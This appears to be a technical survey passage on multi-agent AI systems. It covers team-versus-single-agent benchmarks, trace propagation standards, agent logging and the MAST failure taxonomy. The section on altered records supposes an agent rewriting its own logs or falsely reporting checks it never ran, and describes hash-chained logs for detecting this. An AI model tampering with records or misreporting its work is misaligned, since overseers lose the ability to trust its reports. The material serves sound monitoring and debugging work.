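*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement with the same prompts and tools throughout. Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team: workers under a lead agent, agents that debated one another, independent agents whose outputs were simply joined, and a hybrid with a lead agent and direct messages between workers. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

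| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Best team's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Lead agent and workers |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debate |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debate |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent agents |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

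The table favors teams because it shows the best of four team arrangements, chosen after the results were known. Even so, only financial analysis shows a large gain, a relative improvement of 80.8%. Those tasks divide naturally, since one agent can read the news while others study company filings and operations. Crafting is sequential, and a single agent can look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. The teams added a recipe researcher and an inventory checker, whose work was redundant. Independent agents did worst on the crafting tasks, at 17.0%.

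Kim and colleagues report equal reasoning tokens and a shared cap on iterations, but their results show that the budgets were less closely matched than this suggests. The single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the team with a lead agent, although their overall success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%). These results can both be true only if the team used more tokens in total, and the extra tokens may explain part of the gain on financial tasks.

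The same caution applies to their "error amplification" factor, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results. The factor is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for a team with a lead agent, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for debate and 17.2 for independent agents. Yet independent agents failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (63% versus 53%). A lead agent that checks work before merging it would plausibly contain errors better, but the factor did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other measures of coordination.

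Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it succeeds on more. The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 cases, but each case had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The statistical effect behind the rule is no longer significant after accounting for all the results coming from just six benchmarks.

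Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, using a successor to τ-bench and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent typically needed. In 13 valid comparisons, the team did worse than the single agent 12 times and tied once. It trailed by 28 points on average in the main analysis. In the two cases clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent usually did.

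This team was seriously handicapped because the orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools. When it told the database agent to change records, the agent followed the instructions exactly only a quarter of the time. A later fix raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. The result also depended on the simulated customer, since switching to the benchmark's default simulator turned the tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The experiment is good evidence against applying the 45% rule without checking it, but weaker evidence against dividing customer service in some better way.

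### What it costs two agents to share a problem

*The Collaboration Tax* isolates the cost of coordinating by using puzzles that one agent can usually solve. Its 32 tasks involve finding paths, answering questions about relationships and satisfying sets of constraints. In each, the experimenters split the information so that neither half is enough. For a given model,

tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two copies with half each

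A program grades every answer from 0 to 1, and scores are averaged over 50 runs. The tax is the single agent's average minus the pair's, so averages of 0.90 and 0.60 give a tax of 0.30. The single agent may revise its answer once, while the pair may exchange up to 50 messages.

All 11 models did worse on average in teams than alone. The weakest lost about half of their solo success, and the loss shrank as models became more capable. It was largest on path-finding tasks and smallest on constraint puzzles. Path-finding suffered most because one misunderstanding about position spoils every later step.

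The study divides the breakdown into four stages. At the grounding stage, an agent states something that neither half of the puzzle contains. At the querying stage, it fails to ask its partner for a fact it lacks. At the integration stage, the pair commits to an answer without combining the two halves. At the re-derivation stage, the partner accepts the answer without working it out again. The heat-pump run had a querying failure, because the lead agent never asked what the German figure counted.

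Missing integration was the best single predictor of the tax, but this correlation could not show that it caused the loss. To test this, the experimenters added an instruction for each of the four stages to the agents' prompts. Together, the instructions recovered about 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 points. Leaving out one instruction at a time suggested that re-derivation mattered most for path-finding, grounding for relationships, and querying for constraints, although the estimates were imprecise.

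The experimenters deliberately split the information in these puzzles between two agents, but a developer can often avoid the tax by giving one agent all the information. The measure also leaves out any benefit of dividing the work, such as finishing sooner.

### Coding agents that share a codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of coding agents with single agents on tasks closer to real work. Each agent in a pair adds a different feature to the same software, working in a separate copy and exchanging messages with the other. A task succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

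The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise success. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and harder conflicts. Its "complementary" tasks require two pieces of code to fit together. In the "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. The table gives each arrangement's cost relative to one agent that receives both requests. The last column is that cost divided by the success rate.

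| Kind of task | Arrangement | Success rate | Relative cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| Contradictory | Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 2.2 |
| Contradictory | Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 7.3 |
| Contradictory | Two at once, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 7.1 |
| Complementary | One agent with both requests | 86% | 1.00 | 1.2 |
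| Complementary | Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| Complementary | Two at once, unaware of each other | 57% | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Complementary | Two at once, with messages | 63% | 1.43 | 2.3 |

When the agents worked one after the other, they recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could see the first one's code. Sending each other messages recovered little of it. The pattern was the same in six other combinations of open-weight models and agent software.

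Both benchmarks use tasks that are likely to cause conflict, so they do not show how an average team of software agents would perform. But a company cannot always avoid such situations, because two developers may independently assign their own agents to the same code, and then neither agent has both requests.

### Many small teams

The strongest equal-budget results in favour of teams come from tasks where code can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 12 such tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips and translating a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Every setup used 100 agents, each running Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours. The best result from ten teams of ten beat the best result from 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also beat the result from one team of 100 on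 all four tasks where the researchers tried a team that large.

A simple formula explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + a × σ, where a is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives

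best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7

best of 10 teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

The teams make fewer attempts, but their average is much higher. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so there are no others to choose from. The formula predicted which side would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

These teams had no lead agent and shared notes in a forum. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge, the teams did worse than agents working separately on all three tasks compared, because workers had to wait for the lead agent and could share findings only through it. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for financial analysis. One possible reason is that financial work has separate parts to assign, while the agents in Wang and colleagues' study were all trying to improve the same solution.

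Equal budget here means equal agent-hours, not equal tokens. On one task, Wang and colleagues also tried giving a single agent more time, which might seem a fairer test. Going from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. A bigger obstacle for the research assistant is that no program can score ten heat-pump reports and pick the best.

### Measuring coordination itself

A success rate does not show whether a team worked well together. *MultiAgentBench* (2025) divides tasks into milestones and records which ones a team reaches and which agents contributed. For the heat-pump request, one milestone could be that all three national figures use the same definition. A run that misses only this milestone has a problem with coordination more than with search. Khatua and colleagues note that such benchmarks usually make agents take turns or let them see the same information,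 which hides conflicts between agents working separately.

Duplicated work is hard to measure. Kim and colleagues calculate redundancy from the similarity of agents' outputs, and their teams scored between 0.41 and 0.50. But reports on Norwegian and German heat pumps would look similar even if neither worker had repeated the other's searches. A developer could instead count how many pages more than one worker opened. For code, Mediratta and colleagues tracked which of the first agent's lines remained after the second agent's edits. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote much of the earlier work in 23% of handoffs. Across all sequential runs, the tests for the first agent's request passed 37% of the time after an overwrite and 73% of the time otherwise. Showing the second agent the edit history doubled the rate of overwriting, apparently because it treated the earlier changes as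 mistakes.

Messages per success measures how much a team communicates for each success. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with a lead agent averaged 27.7 turns and 0.39 messages per turn, or about 11 messages a run. At their 46.3% success rate, that is about 23 messages per success. Hybrid teams also needed about 23 but took 44 turns, a difference developers would miss if they didn't record turns as well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) shows that tokens per agent can also be misleading, since this figure was lowest at about eight agents while total tokens kept rising with every agent added.

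A team should also beat its best member, which the majority vote on Colombian law failed to do. Pappu and colleagues (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that teams tend to settle on a compromise below their best member's level. *The Collaboration Tax* reports a similar problem with mixed pairs. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35, and one of each averaged 0.73. The stronger model raised the mixed pair's score well above the midpoint of 0.61, but replacing the weaker model with a second copy of Sonnet would have raised it further.

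### Newer models and the choice of task

Teams of better models still have trouble coordinating. The gap was still large for Claude Opus 4.8. On puzzles, it shrinks as models become more capable, but single agents improve too. Wang and colleagues found that teams of a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained little on tasks that were easy for the model but clearly beat separate agents on hard ones. They also found that, at equal dollar cost, teams of the small Qwen model beat single agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. None of these experiments tested teams of the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the difficulty at which a task becomes worth dividing has probably changed.

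The evidence favours a single agent when each step depends on the last, when the parts of the task must fit together closely, or when all the material fits comfortably into one context. It favours a team when the parts are separate, when there is too much for one agent to read, or when code can pick the best of several results. A team that is no more accurate than a single agent can still be justified if it is faster.

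The heat-pump request has features of both. Searching in three countries is easy to divide among agents, but comparing the figures requires knowing how each country counts. A developer could therefore test a third design alongside the six-agent team and the single agent. Three workers would search in parallel and return the relevant passages with their footnotes, and one agent would do the comparing, writing and checking.

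## How one run is traced across several agents

A developer can see from an eval score that the research assistant wrote a bad heat-pump report, but needs the run's trace to find out why. A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a worker's whole job. Tracing software inside each agent creates the spans and sends them to a shared store.

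### Spans and their parents

Each span has a name, a start time, a duration and an identifier. It also holds the identifier of its parent, which is the span of the operation that started it. When the lead agent starts a worker, for example, the lead agent's span is the parent of the worker's span. Only the span for the whole run has no parent.

The table traces one invented run of the heat-pump request, with times in seconds. For brevity, it leaves out the model calls that the workers, writer and checker make, and all but one of the tool calls. The token figures include the omitted model calls.

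| No. | Span | Parent | Agent | Start | Duration | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole run | none | All | 0 | 300 | – |
| 2 | Lead agent's job | 1 | Lead agent | 0 | 190 | – |
| 3 | Model call: write three briefs | 2 | Lead agent | 0 | 15 | 3,000 |
| 4 | Norwegian search | 2 | Norwegian worker | 15 | 80 | 60,000 |
| 5 | German search | 2 | German worker | 15 | 95 | 70,000 |
| 6 | Tool call: open the statistics page | 5 | German worker | 52 | 3 | – |
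| 7 | French search | 2 | French worker | 15 | 60 | 50,000 |
| 8 | Model call: look for gaps | 2 | Lead agent | 110 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 9 | Second French search | 2 | French worker | 120 | 45 | 30,000 |
| 10 | Model call: merge the findings | 2 | Lead agent | 165 | 25 | 8,000 |
| 11 | Write the report | 1 | Writer | 190 | 50 | 12,000 |
| 12 | Check the citations | 1 | Citation checker | 240 | 60 | 40,000 |

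The run used 278,000 tokens. The agents did 440 seconds of work, but the user waited only 300 seconds because the first three searches overlapped.

The start times also show where the assistant lost time. The French worker returned without its figure at second 75, but the lead agent waited for the German worker until second 110 before checking for gaps. If it had checked the French result at once, the second French search would have finished at second 130 instead of 165, and the user would have had the report 35 seconds earlier. A faster Norwegian worker would not have saved any time, because the lead agent would still have waited for the German one.

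Start times from different machines are comparable only if the machines' clocks agree. If the German worker's clock ran 20 seconds slow, its search would appear to begin five seconds before the user asked the question. The search's duration and its link to its parent would still be correct.

### Passing the identifier from agent to agent

All the spans of a run share one trace identifier. Since the agents may run on different machines, each request from one agent to another has to carry that identifier. Developers call this context propagation.

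The usual format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header named `traceparent`, a line of extra information that travels with a web request. One of its examples is

00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The first two digits give the format version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, and the 16 after that identify the caller's span. The final 01 means the caller may have recorded the request, and later components can use this to decide whether to record it too.

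When the lead agent calls the German worker, its software puts the trace identifier and span 2's identifier into the header. The worker's software reads both, creates span 5 and records span 2 as its parent. When the worker then calls a tool to open the statistics page, it sends the same trace identifier but replaces span 2's identifier with span 5's. Each component needs only the trace identifier and the identifier of its immediate caller's span. The store can later assemble the whole trace, even if the spans arrive out of order.

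The software around the model should pass the run's identifier between agents, because a model that has to copy the 32 digits into a message may change or omit some. If the lead agent puts jobs in a queue instead of calling workers directly, an identifier in the request header only gets as far as the queue, so the software also has to store it with the job.

If the German worker runs on another machine, and a program there discards the header before passing on the job, the worker's tracing software finds no identifier. Under W3C's standard, the software then creates a new one, so the run has two traces and no error appears.

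| | Complete trace | Main trace after the break | Separate German trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans from the table | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Tokens | 278,000 | 208,000 | 70,000 |
| Duration in seconds | 300 | 300 | 95 |

The main trace understates the run's token use by a quarter. It also contains an unexplained pause from second 95, when the Norwegian search ends, to second 110. A dashboard that treats every trace as a run would count two runs with an average length of about 198 seconds. The developer investigating the faulty report would find no German pages in the main trace, and so no sign of the footnote that the worker left out.

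If the worker reads the header but doesn't pass it to its tools, less is missing from the main trace. Span 5 stays in it, but span 6 starts a separate trace.

Such breaks are common. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists lost context and restarted traces among the reasons developers cannot follow a transaction from end to end. A simple test can catch these breaks by checking that each request to the research assistant produces exactly one span without a parent and that this span covers the whole run. A second identifier can help link the pieces of a broken trace. The monitoring company Honeycomb, for instance, groups traces that share a conversation identifier, but this works only if the identifier reached the worker.

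### Tracing standards in late 2026

Trace Context has been a W3C Recommendation, the organisation's final stage of approval, since February 2020. According to the working group's charter, Trace Context Level 2 and Baggage were still Candidate Recommendations, an earlier stage, in August 2025. Trace Context Level 2 is an update that includes rules for random identifiers, and Baggage is a format for sending along properties the developer chooses, such as the name of an eval task. Under the same charter, the group no longer plans to define how trace context travels in protocols other than HTTP, so the designers of those protocols decide.

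W3C's standard connects spans but does not specify what they contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats and tools for monitoring software, is working on specifying their contents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for the operations of an agent system. In the research assistant's trace, span 1 would be an `invoke_workflow` span, and each agent's job would be an `invoke_agent` span. A model call would usually be a `chat` span and a tool call an `execute_tool` span.

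A span can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still contain very little. For a call to a remote agent, the conventions always require the type of operation and the model's provider, but they require the agent's name and the conversation identifier only when these are available. Token counts are recommended, and the text of instructions and messages is recorded only if developers turn it on. The conventions also allow token counts on both an agent's span and the model calls within it, so a program that adds up every count may count the same tokens twice.

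The agent conventions are still in "Development" status, so they can change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also asks the makers of older tracing tools to keep using the old names unless a developer opts in to the new ones. Two workers built with different software may therefore record the same quantity under different names in one trace.

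Adding tracing to another agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work. The agents inspect the framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting data with a tool called Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code.

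Many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for requests from agents to tools. Its 28 July 2026 version documents how a request can carry trace context in its `_meta` field. The field can hold `traceparent`, `baggage` and `tracestate`, the last of which carries extra details for particular tracing products. According to the MCP proposal behind the change, which has Final status, some software already worked this way. Documenting the convention was meant to stop other developers from choosing variant names such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which would break traces.

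Whether a tool's spans join the agent's trace still depends on the software. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing* explains that the agent and the tool produce separate traces by default, which can suit teams that manage them separately. The agent toolkit Strands Agents has to patch version 1 of MCP's Python package to join the traces, while version 2 passes on the trace context without a patch. The official Ruby package delivers the trace identifiers intact, but developers have to connect them to their tracing software themselves, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

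Tracing calls between agents is less standardized. Agents that call each other over HTTP, which the Agent2Agent protocol supports, can use the ordinary `traceparent` header. For the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to client programs such as code editors, there is a proposal to reserve the same three names in its `_meta` field that MCP does.

| Standard | What it covers | Latest status |
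|---|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | Identifiers in HTTP requests | Recommendation since 2020 |
| W3C Trace Context Level 2 and Baggage | Updated identifier rules; properties chosen by the developer | Candidate Recommendations in August 2025 |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Names and contents of spans | Development, with no official release by 21 August 2026 |
| Model Context Protocol | Trace context in requests to tools | Documented in the version of 28 July 2026 |
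| Agent Client Protocol | Trace context between client programs and agents | Proposal |

### Where developers record and what they keep

Common formats are useful only if developers record the right events. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs published between 2024 and August 2026. Of these, 47 mainly analyse logs, 27 mainly reorganise them, and only 16 focus on how to record them.

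Developers can record a run at three levels. A record of the whole run links events as parts of one execution. ReDel, a toolkit for agents that create other agents, keeps this kind of record by logging each agent's creation, state changes and messages. A record of individual calls shows each use of a model or tool. A record of communication shows what passes between agents or between an agent and an outside service. For example, Mishra and colleagues' system keeps an identifier for each delegated task as it moves among agents and tools.

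The reviewed systems record single calls extensively but record communication between agents less consistently. A log must show which agents took part in an exchange and how they were related, as well as what each one did. If the lead agent gives the same worker a second brief, separate logs may show two briefs and two searches but not which brief led to which search.

The contents of the logs also vary. Most include the agents' identities or states, inputs and results, and measurements such as time and tokens. Fewer include the reasons an agent gave for its actions or the permissions it had. Without the permissions, a record that a worker opened a user's private file can't show whether the worker broke a rule against reading such files without consent.

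Most of the systems record events inside the agent framework, where each event can be linked to an agent and its task. This method depends on the framework and misses anything that happens outside it. Other systems record events at the boundary, where an agent's requests reach a tool, a gateway or the operating system. AgentSight, for instance, uses small monitoring programs in the operating system to observe both an agent's exchanges with its model and their effects on the machine. It requires no changes to the agent, but a record made outside the framework contains less information about the task. If all three workers run on one machine, the record may show three page requests without showing which brief each request was for.

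Only a few systems combine the two methods. Combining them would be valuable for the research assistant because the inside record could link a page request to the German brief, and the outside record could confirm that the request happened.

Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence to answer a particular question. In the heat-pump run, for example, a trace with thousands of spans, each with exact times and token counts, would not explain the false comparison. The developer would need the German brief, the text of the statistics page, the worker's summary and the outline for the writer. These texts would show that the footnote was on the page but missing from the summary.

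Converting logs to one format can also hide differences. One framework might label a list of links a "search result", and another might use that label for the pages' full text. Software can convert both to the same type of record, but a count of how many results each worker read would then be meaningless. The survey makes the general point that records with the same structure may not have the same meaning.

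### Four views of one trace

The same spans can answer different questions depending on how a viewer arranges them.

| View | Arrangement | Question it answers | What a developer would see in the heat-pump run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Each span appears under its parent | Which operation started which? | Every agent ran and finished its job |
| Timeline | Spans appear as bars along a clock | What took the time, and what overlapped? | The lead agent waited 35 seconds before reacting to the missing French figure |
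| Message sequence | Messages appear in order, with sender and receiver | What did each agent tell the next? | The brief asked only for a number, and the summary left out the footnote |
| Dependency graph | Arrows run from sources to the results that used them | Where did this claim come from? | The comparison rests on two statistics pages, which the developer can open and compare |

Only the last two views lead to the error, and both need more than the standard minimum. A message sequence requires the text of the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates the Aspire Dashboard, a free viewer that shows a tree of model and tool calls under the agent's span. If the developer has turned on text recording, the viewer can also lay out the messages like a chat, which is easier to read than the raw data many tools display.

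Dependency graphs are harder to build because a span's parent started the operation but did not necessarily supply the information it used. Among the methods the survey describes, PROV-AGENT builds a history of each result from recorded events, and Graph of Trace uses the dependencies that agents report. AgentGraph has a language model extract entities and relations from the trace. The model may infer a relation that did not exist, so AgentGraph links each part of its graph to the spans that support it so that a developer can check it. The method matters most in failure analysis, where FALAT, for example, uses dependencies to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on.

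Graphs usually keep messages, tool inputs and other details as attachments or summaries, so a developer who finds the two statistics pages in a graph still has to read the messages to learn where the footnote disappeared. For long runs, a tool called DiLLS summarizes the run at three levels: the overall plan, each agent's actions and outcomes, and the individual operations.

AGDebugger (Epperson and colleagues, 2025) also lets a person return to a saved point in a run, change a message and let the agents continue. This creates an alternative continuation, which a developer has to keep separate from the record of the original run.

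### Sources and reasons that a trace can miss

A tree allows each span only one parent, but a result can have several sources. In the research assistant's trace, span 10 merges the findings of spans 4, 5, 7 and 9, but its parent is the lead agent's job. OpenTelemetry's format also lets a span link to spans other than its parent, so span 10 could link to all four searches. Those links would not show which search supplied which sentence of the report. To record that, the assistant's software would have to keep an identifier for the source page and passage with every figure as it moves from worker to lead agent to writer.

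An agent's stated reasons are another uncertain part of the record, because they may not describe what caused its action. The German worker might write that it left out the footnote because the brief asked only for a number. But the footnote may have had little effect on the model's answer because it came at the end of a long page. A developer could test the stated reason by changing the brief and replaying that step.

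When a log doesn't record an agent's reasons, software can try to reconstruct them. Watson, one of the tools in the survey, infers possible reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. This reconstruction is less direct evidence than the agent's own statement, because the agent didn't produce it. Developers can use it to decide what to test, but they should label it as an inference so that nobody mistakes it for part of the original record.

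### Private data and altered records

The text that best explains a failure is also the most likely to contain private information. A user may mention an illness in a request, or a worker may read the user's files. OpenTelemetry notes that, for this reason, telemetry from agents leaves out prompts and tool inputs by default and keeps only data such as model names, token counts and durations. With those settings, nobody could find the cause of the heat-pump error from the trace.

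The research assistant's developer could record full text in eval runs, where the requests are invented. For real users, the trace could hold only a reference to each message, with the messages themselves kept in a separate store that has fewer authorised readers and an earlier deletion date. This keeps the messages available for an investigation without showing them to everyone who looks at response times.

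The identifiers also create a privacy risk. W3C forbids personal information in `traceparent` and `tracestate`, and warns that an outside service could use a shared trace identifier to connect separate requests. If all three workers sent the same identifier to one website, its owner could tell that their requests belonged to a single task. W3C considers this danger more theoretical than practical, and allows services to restart the trace to avoid it. A better option is for the research assistant to record each page request in its own span and send no trace header to public websites, which would not return any spans anyway. Baggage needs more caution because the developer decides what goes into it, and a user's email address placed there could reach every tool the assistant calls.

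According to W3C, an attacker could also send forged identifiers to a public service to mix up the records of unrelated requests, or ask it to record so much that tracing slows the service or becomes expensive. A service can limit the damage by treating trace headers from unknown callers differently from those sent by authenticated callers.

An agent with access to its own logs could delete or rewrite records of what it did. It can also report something false without altering any records. Suppose the citation checker reports that it opened all 12 links in the heat-pump report, but the separate server that fetches pages recorded only nine requests. The server's record is stronger evidence, provided that the checker cannot change it and has no other way to open pages.

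Developers can make alterations easier to detect by chaining the records together. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The fingerprint of record number n then includes the fingerprint of the record before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If an agent changes record 5 in a log of 12, the fingerprints of that record and every later one no longer match. An agent that can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the software has to regularly send the latest one to a machine that the agent cannot reach. The chain of fingerprints protects records only after the software has made them. It would not reveal that the checker had invented three of its 12 page visits, but the page server's record would.

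## What studies of annotated traces find going wrong

The heat-pump run's trace explains one bad report. To learn which problems recur, researchers label what went wrong in many traces and count the labels. The best-known result is MAST, a failure taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues built from runs that used models from 2024 and early 2025. An October 2026 study of agents that debate one another applied similar methods to twice as many runs.

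### How researchers turn traces into categories

The method, called grounded theory, comes from the social sciences. Experts read traces and describe each problem in their own words, without a list to choose from. They group similar descriptions, name and define each group, and continue until new traces produce no new groups. Cemri and colleagues began with more than 150 traces from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours labelling.

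The categories are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. When three annotators separately labelled five traces, their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.24. They rewrote, split, merged and dropped definitions until they agreed. Kappa was then 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. New traces were necessary because people who have just argued over a trace will agree about it even if the definitions are still vague.

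OpenAI's o1 then labelled the remaining traces. When its instructions included definitions and examples, it agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, the kappa was 0.58.

### The 14 failure modes of MAST

The October 2025 version of MAST covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building or running agent teams. The dataset's public page, *MAD*, lists eight benchmarks and five language models. Two of the frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate software companies by assigning agents roles such as programmer and tester.

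Cemri and colleagues sort the 14 modes into three categories. System design accounts for 44.2% of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%. These are shares of all labels, and one run can have several, so they are not the percentages of runs with each problem. The examples in the table's last column are invented.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels | How it could appear in the research assistant |
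|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | 11.8% | The report leaves out last year's installations |
| System design | Disobeying a role | 1.5% | The citation checker rewrites the report |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% | A worker runs the same search five times |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | The lead agent forgets that it already has the German figure |
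| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | The lead agent orders more searches after every figure is in |
| Misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | The writer drops the outline and starts again from the request |
| Misalignment | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | A worker guesses which heat pumps to count |
| Misalignment | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | The French worker ends up studying boiler prices |
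| Misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% | The German worker leaves out the footnote |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The writer disregards a correction from the checker |
| Misalignment | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | A worker decides to open the statistics page but opens a news article |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | The lead agent sends the outline on without the French figure |
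| Verification | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | The checker opens the links but never compares definitions |
| Verification | Incorrect checks | 9.1% | The checker confirms a figure that is not on the page |

Cemri and colleagues give an example of withheld information from AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent read the app's documentation, which describes the username as the account's phone number, but tried the email address. When the app rejected the login, the agent reported that the credentials were wrong and asked for new ones, without mentioning that the app expected a phone number. The supervisor did not ask what kind of username the app expected. The misunderstanding and the failed logins continued until the task failed.

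At least two labels fit this run, because one agent withheld a fact and the other failed to ask for it. Cemri and colleagues warn more generally that a missing fact could also mean that an agent ignored a message or lost part of its history. Withholding is the rarest of the 14 modes, possibly because it is hard to spot. An annotator has to notice that a fact from one part of the trace is absent from another, as with the German footnote.

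The verification category covers checks that agents skipped or did badly. ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves, because they checked little more than whether the code compiled and had comments. If a checker misses an error that began earlier, MAST classifies the failure by where the error began. The verification category's 23.5% share may therefore understate how many failures a better check could have caught.

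MAST also does not count wasted work as a failure if the user would still get the right result. In another AppWorld run, two agents took ten rounds to fetch ten songs one at a time, although a single request could have fetched all ten.

### A small improvement to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues used their labels to decide what to change in ChatDev. They tightened the role descriptions in its workflow while keeping the same model, GPT-4o, and the same requests. ChatDev then succeeded on 11 of 32 programming tasks (34.4%), up from 8 (25.0%).

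If each task ran once, and the change fixed three tasks and broke none, the improvement could be due to chance. Even if neither version were better, three changed results would all favour the same version a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). The new descriptions also made the checking roles stricter, so any improvement could have come from clearer roles, stricter checks or both.

A separate change, a review of whether the program met the overall goal, raised success by 15.6 percentage points over the original, or five tasks. By the same calculation, the chance of five task outcomes all changing in the same direction is about 6%. Both results are encouraging, but 32 tasks are too few to establish gains of this size.

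### How reliable the labels are

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for human labelling, averaged over the second and third rounds, which covered ten traces in total. The model that produced most of the dataset's labels had a kappa of 0.77 against human labels, measured on only the five traces of the third round.

The model's labeling mistakes matter most for rare failure modes. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, 83% of its marks were right, and its overall accuracy was 94%. These figures imply that when a failure mode was absent, the model still marked it about 3% of the time. If that rate held for every mode, the model would mark a mode present in 1% of runs in nearly 4% of them, and almost four in five of those marks would be false. The share for withheld information is therefore much less certain than the share for repeated steps.

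Other researchers have found it harder to agree on labels. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failures from public discussions of software on GitHub. In a pilot, their kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4. After they clarified the rules, two people labelling 150 failures reached 0.65 to 0.71, depending on what they were labelling. In *MAESTRO*, several models used as judges also disagreed about detailed causes, even when given identical inputs and definitions.

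The shares also change with the sample. Failing to ask for clarification made up 11.7% of labels in an April 2025 version of MAST, based on just over 200 traces, and 6.8% in the October version. Both versions cover older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agent teams in late 2026 repeat steps or stop too early.

Different systems also fail in different ways. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used MAST to label failed runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. The dominant errors were incorrect checks and ignoring another agent's input. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of MAST's own labels. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep a private context. It found no counterpart to repeated steps, MAST's most common failure mode, but found new problems, such as an agent never discovering what another one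 can do.

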